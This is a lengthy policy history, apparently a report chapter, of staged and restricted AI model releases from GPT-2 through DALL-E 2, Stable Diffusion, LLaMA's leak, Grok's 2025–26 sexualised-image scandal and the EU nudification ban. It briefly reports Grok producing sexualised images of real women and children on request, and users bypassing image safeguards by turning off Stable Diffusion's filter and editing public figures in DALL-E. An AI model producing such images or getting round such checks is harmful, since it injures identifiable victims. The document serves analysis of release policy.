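On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University put a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 online for anyone to download. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes the method. The team started with Grover's published code, kept most of its settings, and changed the training objective to match GPT-2's. OpenAI had not released its dataset, so they rebuilt it from the description, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, then removing duplicates, very short texts and Wikipedia.

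The post put the training cost at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided free. Shevlane found that the whole project used about $500,000 worth, most of it wasted, because the pair trained ten versions and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought someone could do it for under $10,000 by letting a single run take more than a month.

Gokaslan and colleagues reported that the copy's perplexities were similar to the original's on most datasets. Shevlane compared the published results and judged the copy generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version.

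They gave two reasons for publishing. The first was that OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being hard, and two master's students with no experience of language modelling had just managed it, so many other people could too. The second was that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed one. The first reason is a strong argument that withholding the model would not stop a determined group, but a weaker argument that it would not slow down everybody else, because fewer spammers could train a model for $50,000 than could download one.

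In September, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that users could steer towards a chosen style, such as that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Critics of OpenAI had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to propagandists, a limitation that CTRL partly overcame. Salesforce attached a list of uses to avoid but admitted that it had no legal force. Later that month, the Grover team released its largest model, arguing that similar models were already public. None of these teams had discussed its release plans with OpenAI's policy staff.

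Google's free computing helps explain how students got so far. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted papers showing how easily its own chips could train models like GPT-2, when training them on NVIDIA's chips took much more programming. Google's cloud team also asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. OpenAI could appeal to other researchers' sense of responsibility, but it had no way to counter two hardware companies competing to make replication easy.

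### Publicity stunt, obstruction or rehearsal

Many researchers thought OpenAI's caution was advertising. GPT-2 beat the previous record on one standard test by only 0.8 points, and one researcher tweeted, "So it's dangerous now." Shevlane points out that the suspicion was hard to avoid, because a company that calls its model uniquely dangerous is also calling it a breakthrough, and academics already felt that corporate laboratories took too much credit. OpenAI had added to the suspicion by showing the full model to journalists before other scientists could see it.

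The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to this and to the lack of a rigorous risk assessment behind OpenAI's list of dangers. It also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. There, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the manufacturer, waits for a patch and then publishes. Fake news has no manufacturer to tell or patch to wait for, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publication. The criticism was fair at the time, and the staged plan OpenAI announced in May addressed part of it.

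In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang argued that secrecy was the wrong defence against this kind of technology. Zhang thought restricting access made sense for destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, because knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but that tools that deceive lose much of their power once people know what they can do. Stalin's doctored photographs worked on a public that trusted photographs, Zhang argued, while Photoshop has done limited damage because everyone has heard of it. Zhang would still have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. A reply in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*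 (2019), published on fast.ai, the website of a group that teaches machine learning, made the case for release because few people had argued it carefully, but declined to say which side was right.

Zhang argues that public awareness is the best protection against machine-written lies. If so, the alarmed headlines were useful whatever OpenAI's motives, which complicates the charge that it was seeking publicity.

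The complaint about blocked research has better evidence behind it. OpenAI chose only four partner groups. Zellers recalled that OpenAI offered his team a restricted demonstration of a mid-sized model, which was useless for their planned work, so they built Grover. The Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2 at first but couldn't get access. Both teams might well have trained a model anyway, but OpenAI's tight limits on researchers clearly helped produce the replicas that undercut its limits on everyone else. OpenAI's staff replied that the hardest questions were about politics and propaganda, on which AI researchers had no special knowledge. That was a good reason to bring in disinformation experts but a poor reason to keep AI researchers out, especially as a member of the policy team warned in April that the company had nowhere near enough research to decide well.

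OpenAI's main defence, from the start, was that GPT-2 was a rehearsal. In its February announcement, it called the decision "an experiment", admitted that it might be wrong, and said it expected safety concerns about publication to grow. The senior employee told Shevlane that the release was partly "a symbolic thing", meant to change publication habits before the change became urgent. In November, OpenAI said it had continued the staged release, even though larger models were already public, to give other developers a complete test case. If the release had been only a publicity stunt, OpenAI would have had little reason to continue after the press had moved on. Still, the same employee acknowledged that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to publish, so rivals influenced the timetable more than the announcement suggested.

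### What the delay achieved

OpenAI delayed people who could use a finished model but not train one, including small-time spammers, hobbyists and most academics. It did not delay governments or any group with good engineers and $50,000. The more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 by August could have used their copies privately at any time. Only OpenAI's partners and the researchers Zellers gave access to had anything like a preparation window, which mainly produced better knowledge of how poorly detectors worked.

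The first comparable public model arrived 189 days after the announcement, and OpenAI released its full model 75 days later. Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed malicious actors by about four to seven months and calls it "a partial success". Rivals copied the restraint, some explicitly, but nearly all did so only for months and gave up little by doing it. OpenAI relaxed its limits in steps it had announced in May, and it took the last step after substitutes were already public.

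The lack of visible harm doesn't show whether the staged release was worth doing, because the delay may have prevented misuse or GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse on the day it published the full model, so that finding mostly reflected what people had done with the weaker versions. Detectors also made many mistakes, so a competent disinformation campaign might have gone unnoticed.

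In hindsight, GPT-2 looks too weak to have mattered much. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, noted that anyone could by then train a model of its class for about $20 and download far more powerful ones. He linked to a retrospective by Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and compared the episode to being right about the direction of a financial trade but wrong about the timing. But OpenAI had to decide in February 2019, when it didn't know how useful the model would be to criminals or how fast others would catch up. If the purpose was rehearsal, the value of the staged release depends not on the harm GPT-2 did or didn't do but on what developers did with stronger models, beginning with GPT-3 in 2020, which OpenAI offered only through an interface it controlled.

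## GPT-3 and LLaMA, 2020 to 2023: from controlled access to downloadable weights

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the full GPT-2. It did not release the weights. On 11 June it opened an API that let outside developers send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and get back its continuation. This was stricter than the staged release of GPT-2, and GPT-3 cost rivals far more to copy.

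### Renting out GPT-3

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights: the revenue would pay for research, few organisations could have run such large models anyway, and OpenAI could change or withdraw access if a use turned out to be harmful. Because selling access made money, a rival could copy this cautious approach without giving up much. Holding back GPT-2, by contrast, had earned OpenAI nothing.

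The API began as a private beta with a waiting list. Admitted developers could experiment, but they needed OpenAI's approval before they released an application to the public. Reviewers asked how risky the application was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. They also asked how open-ended it was, because a tool that lets anyone generate unlimited text on any subject is much easier to abuse than one limited to a single topic, with a person checking the output. OpenAI said it would cut off applications used for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns.

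Academic researchers applied separately, and tens of thousands had done so by September 2020. OpenAI started with very few of them. Its first partners included the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, the Grover team's two institutions. Also in September 2020, OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using the model, which produced 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021).

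OpenAI then loosened the limits in steps. The dates below come from OpenAI (2021) and from the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026).

| Date | Who could use the API | Check before an application went live |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Developers admitted from a waiting list | OpenAI had to approve it |
| 18 November 2021 | Anyone in a supported country | OpenAI still reviewed it |
| 25 October 2022 | The same | Developers submitted it but no longer waited for an answer |
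| 9 November 2022 | The same | None; OpenAI monitored use instead |

Three weeks after the last of these changes, OpenAI launched ChatGPT to the general public.

OpenAI credited the end of the waiting list to better safeguards, including models that followed instructions more reliably and a free content filter. It also narrowed the permitted uses by banning some material, such as adult content, because its systems could not reliably tell harmful examples from acceptable ones. Competition may also have played a part. In August 2021 AI21 had launched Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a model of about GPT-3's size, through an API that anyone could sign up for. OpenAI did not mention competition, and the timing alone proves little, but a waiting list prevents much less misuse when people can get a similar model without waiting.

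Running the API taught OpenAI things that the GPT-2 release could not have, because it could look at what customers were doing with GPT-3. With GPT-2 it could only search the internet for signs of misuse. By March 2022 OpenAI had caught and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). That figure is a minimum, since OpenAI couldn't count the misuse it failed to detect. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped the length of outputs to make fake articles harder to produce, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the bigger risk.

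### How long followers took

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from Rethink Priorities, traced how models like GPT-3 spread up to late 2022. Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3, and interviewed or corresponded with about 30 experts. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it had a similar design and its training took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of GPT-3's total.

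Google's sister company DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 came out, but kept it private. Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. It was the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 and the first model of its class whose weights many outsiders could get. Between Gopher and OPT-175B, Baidu and Inspur in China, AI21 in Israel, and Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA in the United States all announced models that Cottier judged comparable to GPT-3 or better, but none of them made the weights widely available.

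Replication became much cheaper over those two years, by Cottier's estimates:

| | GPT-3, 2020 | OPT-175B, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trials and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These figures are rough, and Cottier estimates GPT-3's total computing cost at between $15 million and $130 million. Much of the fall in cost came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Published methods and free training software also made the engineering easier.

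The main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of experienced engineers. A team with plenty of one could get by with less of the other. Cottier estimated that with a computing budget of $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the skill and hardware to replicate the model. A budget of $10 million allowed for more mistakes, and about four people with two years' relevant experience between them might have managed it. Training data cost around a thirtieth as much as computing.

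A shortage of computing limited EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that set out to replicate GPT-3 and publish it. One of its founders was Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 as a student in 2019. The cloud company CoreWeave gave the group free computing, but not enough. The group's largest model, released in February 2022, had 20 billion parameters and performed worse than GPT-3. By contrast, two master's students had copied GPT-2 within about six months using donated computing. Cottier was 85% confident that in GPT-3's first two years every publicly known model of its class came from a company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one.

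Published detail helped followers, but less than money did. In all of Cottier's case studies, developers published the model's design and training settings. Reusing GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI about a month, but it lost about two months to the lack of public training code and about four weeks to the lack of a ready-made dataset. Meta had more engineers and lost only about two weeks to the missing code. Cottier calls the wider process a "diffusion cascade", in which papers, software, datasets and smaller models from several developers gradually provide most of what a follower needs to build a model that nobody has released.

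As with GPT-2, withholding the weights mainly delayed people who could run the model but not train one. Cottier estimated the size of that group from BLOOM, an open model of similar size released in July 2022. Perhaps 5,000 people had the skills to run it on rented hardware, though the estimate ranges from 100 to 45,000. They could produce 150 million words a day for about $240. The same amount of text from GPT-3 cost about $4,000, and OpenAI could monitor the customer. For someone planning a disinformation campaign, downloadable weights cut the cost from the millions needed to train a model to an amount one person could pay. Closed weights and expensive training delayed that option by about two years, compared with the four to seven months that Shevlane estimated for GPT-2.

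Cottier warns that many of the estimates span a factor of ten and that the conclusions generalise from a few cases in one field. The 23-month lag is firmer because it rests mostly on publication dates.

### What the announcement gave away

Keeping the weights closed did little to slow the strongest rivals. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but in Cottier's view they didn't appreciate how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improved with size. OpenAI showed them both by publishing its results. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the things that sped followers up, ahead of donated computing and free training software.

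Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. Several facts support this. GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than past growth in the computing power used for training would have suggested. Nobody else announced a comparable model for a year, which fits with rivals starting their projects after seeing GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

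There is also evidence against a large effect. Irving said DeepMind had begun building larger models before GPT-3 appeared, and Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than its size.

OpenAI seems to have understood that publicity for GPT-3 could help its rivals. It deliberately wrote a dull paper and published it without the blog post that usually accompanied a major result. Online interest stayed low for about seven weeks. Then, in mid-July, people testing the API began posting examples of GPT-3 writing working software, and interest rose sharply. The API kept the weights private but let customers show every rival what the model could do. Withholding a model's weights while demonstrating its abilities may therefore slow the weakest followers but help the strongest move faster.

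Developers could instead say nothing about a model, and some did for limited periods. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper about four months later than it could have, and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for about nine months. Both companies seem to have waited partly because they wanted to delay wide access to powerful models. Cottier thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models, but does not estimate by how much. Silence is hard to keep up for long, though, because a company can't sell a model it hasn't announced, and it also can't warn anyone about the model.

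### From approved researchers to everyone

OpenAI's caution in restricting access to GPT-3 also prompted other groups to release open alternatives. Meta's paper on OPT-175B said that restricted access had limited researchers' ability to study how large language models work. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers organised by Hugging Face and French public bodies, built BLOOM because only a few industrial laboratories had full access to such models. French research agencies contributed about €3 million of computing. Some other companies, including AI21 and Inspur, imitated OpenAI's API instead.

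| Model | Developer and date | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, February 2022 | Anyone, for any purpose |
| OPT-175B | Meta, May 2022 | Approved researchers, for noncommercial use |
| BLOOM | BigScience, July 2022 | Anyone, under a licence that bans certain uses |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), August 2022 | People whose applications the developers approved |
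| LLaMA | Meta, February 2023 | Approved researchers, for noncommercial use, until the leak |
| Llama 2 | Meta, July 2023 | Anyone who accepted Meta's licence, including most businesses |

Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* offered the model to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Cottier thought hundreds to thousands of people could qualify. Any of them could have passed the weights on, but Cottier knew of no leak by late 2022. There was little to gain from leaking them, because OPT-175B was slightly worse than GPT-3 and needed expensive hardware, and by July 2022 anyone could download BLOOM instead.

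LLaMA was a much more tempting target. In March 2022 DeepMind had reported that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated that a developer who acted on this finding could match GPT-3 with a far smaller model and about a third of the computing. Meta took this approach with LLaMA, which it announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests and that the largest was competitive with PaLM, Google's best published model of 2022. The 13-billion version could run on a single graphics chip, while BLOOM needed eight.

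Meta vetted applicants for LLaMA's weights, as it had for OPT-175B. Solaiman had thought vetting a worthwhile but unreliable barrier for downloadable models. About a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) cited a Vice report that this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Meta said it would continue its open research.

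In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could yet freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3. If that was right, the LLaMA leak probably first made this possible, about 33 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had kept its own weights secure throughout, but it had no say in how Meta guarded LLaMA, and the public got a better model than the one OpenAI was withholding.

Meta dropped the vetting for its next release. On 18 July 2023 it published Llama 2 under a licence that let almost anyone use the model for free, in business as well as research. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and the licence prohibited using Llama 2 to improve a competing language model. The leak may have made it easier to drop the vetting, because anyone Meta turned away could already find the first LLaMA elsewhere. But Meta also had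 commercial reasons to give away what its competitors were selling, and the sequence of events doesn't show whether those reasons or the leak mattered more.

### Rules on use, and who can enforce them

As downloadable weights spread, OpenAI, AI21 and the Canadian company Cohere jointly recommended on 2 June 2022 that every provider of language models publish rules against harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and build systems to enforce them. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) suggested content filters, limits on how much text each customer can generate, monitoring for unusual activity, and approval of applications before launch. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft contributed supportive quotations but did not promise in them to follow the recommendations.

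The statement is good evidence that usage policies had become a norm among companies that sold access through APIs, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's example had caused it. All three companies sold access in the same way and had the same reasons to keep spammers off their systems. AI21 had followed OpenAI on GPT-2 out of respect for its colleagues there, but by 2022 it had its own business to protect. The list also wasn't binding. Less than five months later, OpenAI dropped one of the suggested measures when it stopped making developers wait for approval.

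The three companies had drawn their advice from running APIs, but hoped it would also help developers who published their weights. By mid-2023, some of those developers had adopted written rules much like those for hosted models. BigScience released BLOOM under a Responsible AI License, which lets people use a model only if they avoid a list of harmful uses, and Stable Diffusion's developers chose a licence from the same family. Meta attached an acceptable use policy to Llama 2 that prohibited, among other things, violence, weapons development, fraud and disinformation.

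OpenAI could close a rule-breaking customer's account the same day, but a developer cannot cut off access to a model that has been downloaded. When someone breaks the licence, the developer has to hear about it, find out who did it and go to court, which, as Solaiman notes, takes time and money. The leak weakened Meta's position further, because people who got LLaMA from 4chan had never signed its agreement.

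The commercial conditions in Llama 2's licence are probably much easier to enforce than the ones meant to prevent harm. A licence has some force against established businesses with public products. Meta can easily tell whether a company with 700 million users is running the model, and that company's lawyers will read the terms. A fraudster working from a private computer is already breaking the criminal law and is unlikely to follow a licence. The terms against harmful use may still give a hosting company grounds to drop a customer.

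Not every developer restricted how its models could be used. EleutherAI had released its models without such limits, and in September 2023 the French company Mistral AI published Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows any use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, came with a similarly permissive licence. Permissive licences made almost no difference to criminals, but they removed a legal complication for businesses, which gave developers competing for users a reason to drop the limits.

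OpenAI has since tightened the rules on its hosted models. From 20 November 2026, it requires companies that resell direct access to get its approval first, and its expanded ban on using outputs to build competing models covers labels, scores and corrections as well as training text.

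## DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion: restrictions on image generation

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a model that turns a written description into a realistic picture. People could use it only through OpenAI's website, under tighter limits than those on GPT-3. Less than five months later, the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download and run on a home computer. Image generators are a useful test of cautious release because one of their worst abuses, making sexual pictures of real people, takes little skill and has identifiable victims, whereas it was hard to tell whether machine-written propaganda had harmed anyone.

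### The limits on DALL-E 2

OpenAI gave the first preview of DALL-E 2 to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) soon reported that about 400 people had access, including OpenAI employees and board members, and that none could use the model commercially. Outside experts OpenAI had invited to look for flaws had recommended starting with trusted users. In May, Jang's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist.

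OpenAI also removed violent and sexual images from the training data so that the model would be worse at drawing them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that researchers gathered a few hundred examples of each category, trained a program to recognise similar images, and set it to discard anything doubtful. It discarded about 5% of the dataset, most of which broke no rule. OpenAI preferred to remove too much because it could always train the model on more images later, whereas removing something the model has already learned is much harder.

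As a side effect, the filter removed more pictures of women than of men, probably because women appear in sexualised settings more often on the web. The word "woman" became 14% rarer in the captions, compared with 6% for "man". A test model trained on the filtered data drew men almost every time it was asked for a chief executive. OpenAI largely corrected this by giving more weight in training to the kinds of picture the filter had made scarcer.

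In July OpenAI began inviting a million people from the waitlist. By then, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), the company was rejecting uploaded photographs with realistic faces and attempts to depict celebrities and politicians. Its rules prohibited adult, violent and political images, and software and staff monitored what people made.

These limits worked well against sexual images. In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive material out of DALL-E 2. Reddit users had tried prompts such as "transparent swimsuit", and OpenAI often banned them for it. Jang reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or shared images and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, which is fewer than 2 in every 10,000 images.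 However, OpenAI had chosen most of the early users, and the figure leaves out anything its systems missed.

The block on public figures was less effective. *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (phpfastnews, 2024), a copy of a September 2022 Washington Post article, describes how the Post's reporter uploaded and edited pictures of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. The reporter also got a realistic picture of protesters breaking down the gates of the White House.

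OpenAI had rejected its outside testers' strictest advice, a ban on uploading or generating photorealistic faces. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told the Washington Post that a ban would have kept the company from learning how to offer the feature safely. Instead, OpenAI asked early users not to share realistic faces on social media, a request it dropped in June.

### Google's stricter choice

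Google soon revealed two image generators, Imagen and Parti. It did not release the models or their code, or offer a public demonstration, because it worried about bias, harassment and misinformation. This was stricter than anything OpenAI had done. Google justified it by the dangers of the technology and did not mention OpenAI's example, so the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced Google. Google's existing business also gave it more to lose from a scandal than a start-up had, and less need for the revenue.

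Midjourney, a start-up, opened its generator to the public in July with looser rules, which its chief executive compared to a PG-13 film rating. But the company hosted the model itself, employed or recruited 40 moderators, and could add filters when users made something vile.

### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in stages. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported more than 10,000 testers making 1.7 million images a day. The company then offered the model to researchers, who numbered just over a thousand according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The hosted version refused sexual and violent prompts, much as DALL-E 2 did, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022). But the stages lasted only weeks, and the last one could not be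 reversed.

The weights leaked before the public release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August, records that users of the message board 4chan obtained the model and made pornographic fakes of celebrities. Stability AI released the model publicly on 22 August (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*), so the leak brought public access forward by only about five days. But it showed how poorly vetting protects downloadable files. LLaMA leaked on the same site roughly six months later.

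Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a responsible-use licence like BLOOM's and a program to detect and remove unwanted images. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the company told users that they could readily adjust the program. Casper and colleagues found that it worked poorly and that users could simply turn it off.

Stable Diffusion came out less than five months after DALL-E 2, whereas an open model of GPT-3's class had taken 23 months to appear. The gap was shorter mainly because image models were so much smaller. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion in about a month on a cluster of 4,000 chips, and it ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. People who would have had to rent a server to run BLOOM could run Stable Diffusion at home, so publishing its weights gave far more people the capability.

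Casper and colleagues hold OpenAI partly responsible, because it proved that such a model was possible and published much of its method. Stability AI credited DALL-E 2 and Imagen among its sources. In its document on DALL-E 2's dangers, which Vox quoted, OpenAI had warned that the preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies". However, Stable Diffusion's main technical basis was earlier work by researchers in Heidelberg and Munich, who would probably have produced an open model without OpenAI, though perhaps later and with less money.

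According to the Taipei Times (2022), Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, published Stable Diffusion partly because he did not want a handful of technology firms to control AI, and he thought a rise in fake images was inevitable, so people would have to adjust. He called restrictions like OpenAI's "paternalistic" and said people who used the tool unethically should take personal responsibility. He also expected the hundreds of thousands of people building on the model to develop countermeasures.

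Hugh Zhang had made a similar argument about adjustment for GPT-2. The argument is somewhat persuasive for political fakes but much less so for sexual images, because a schoolgirl whose classmates share a fake nude of her suffers even if they all know it is fake.

### Why OpenAI loosened its limits

| 2022 | OpenAI's limits on DALL-E 2 | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| April | Preview for 200 trusted users | |
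| May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | Google revealed Imagen but withheld it |
| June | Users could share realistic faces | |
| July | A million invitations, with paid credits | Midjourney opened to the public |
| August | | Stability AI published Stable Diffusion |
| September | Users could upload faces; no more waitlist | |
| November | Outside developers could build DALL-E 2 into their apps | Stability AI removed sexual images from its training data |

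OpenAI allowed face uploads about four weeks after Stable Diffusion's public release, and dropped the waitlist little more than a week later, on 28 September. The timing suggests that competition influenced these decisions, as does the fact that anyone waiting for an invitation could use a rival for free. Gizmodo wrote in *DALL-E AI Art Generator Finally Opens Doors to Wider Internet* that other systems had caught up, at least in popularity, and the Post wrote that upstarts had "eroded" OpenAI's ability to lead by example. Competition had mattered from the start. In the spring, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some of its researchers were keen to release DALL-E 2 because they saw others catching up.

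OpenAI gave a different explanation. It said months of real use had helped it build filters that better rejected sexual and violent requests, and new ways to detect misuse. It also cited demand for face uploads. In an email quoted by Gizmodo (2022), it described people who wanted to edit family photos and a reconstructive surgeon who used DALL-E to show patients possible results. The filters plausibly did improve, since OpenAI had by then watched people make many millions of images, but its waitlist announcement gave no figures that outsiders could check.

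The earlier steps support OpenAI's account. It had widened access in May and again in July, before Stable Diffusion was public, and it had always described the preview as the first phase of a wider release. Competition probably led OpenAI to loosen restrictions sooner, but it already intended to loosen them. If so, the public lost some weeks of extra caution about who could use DALL-E 2, a modest loss.

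OpenAI kept its limits on what people could make. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million users in November, and the company still prohibited sexual images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers the next model, describes refusals by ChatGPT and programs that screen requests. A likely reason is that a waitlist turned away every sort of customer, while a ban on pornography turned away only people who wanted pornography. Some businesses would also have avoided a generator without such a ban.

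### Stability AI's partial reversal

In November 2022, three months after first releasing Stable Diffusion, Stability AI adopted one of OpenAI's precautions by removing sexual images from the training data for version 2.0. It also changed how the model processed prompts to make it harder for users to imitate celebrities or named artists. Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that Mostaque explained the removal of sexual images by saying that a model able to draw both children and pornography was likely to lead to disaster, so the company had to give up one of them.

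Mostaque's reason for the restrictions was what the model could do. OpenAI's example played no visible part, although Stability AI appears to be following its lead. Meyer thought it reasonable to assume that Stability AI made the changes affecting artists and celebrities to avoid lawsuits.

Many users were furious and complained of censorship, and some said the model had become worse at drawing in general. Creative Bloq (2022) quoted one who reassured the others that they would be able to "generate your favorite celeb naked soon". The user had a point. OpenAI had filtered its training data on the grounds that it is easier to teach a model something new than to make it forget, and anyone can teach a model with open weights. Users could also keep the earlier version, so filtering would have achieved far more in August, before anyone had an unfiltered copy.

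### The harm since

Sexual deepfakes were a problem before these models. Casper and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, almost all of them showing women. But older methods required many pictures of the victim, or time and skill. A user could adapt Stable Diffusion to a particular person with three to five photographs.

People then shared their adapted models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for producing pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Many of the variants' descriptions made plain that they were meant for sexual images, though not every download led to one. This is the best evidence that open release itself added to the harm,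 because each variant depends on a published model that others could retrain.

In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, studied a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of them illegal under British law. The IWF warned that offenders could download everything they needed and generate images offline, where nobody could detect them. It later found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

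Stable Diffusion's training data made this worse. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B, the web dataset used to train early versions, contained more than 3,000 suspected images of child abuse. His finding makes a much stronger case for OpenAI's decision to filter images before training, which had seemed overcautious because the filter also removed many harmless pictures.

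The IWF's counts can't show how much of the abuse open models caused, because they depend partly on how hard analysts look, and an image rarely shows which model produced it. Still, the pattern fits the finding by Kapoor and colleagues that open models add considerable risk of this kind. OpenAI's caution kept its own product from contributing much, but it did little for victims because abusers had a free substitute within months.

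### Grok, 2025 to 2026

The largest public scandal involved a closed model, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to have Grok edit any picture posted on the site. Users began asking it to put women, and sometimes children, into bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results as public replies.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group's broad definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear or underwear, so many of the images would not have been illegal. Even if only a small fraction were illegal, that would mean a very large number of victims in less than two weeks.

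xAI had every control that Stability AI had given away, but it had chosen to offer fewer limits as a selling point. OpenAI's example had shown for more than three years that a company could block such images and still attract millions of users. This did not persuade a rival that saw permissiveness as an advantage.

Governments had more success. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. Within a few weeks, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Because xAI hosted Grok, outside pressure could still work after the harm had begun.

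### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The European Union then made the precaution law. Its ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

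The ban covers more than apps built for undressing people. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, it also covers a general image generator if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" against it. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Both resemble what OpenAI did with DALL-E 2, which would make it hard for a provider to argue that they are impractical.

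However, OpenAI's example probably did not cause the law. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added their own version in March 2026. The Grok scandal happened between the proposal and these additions. By then, DALL-E 2's restrictions had been public for almost four years without prompting a similar ban.

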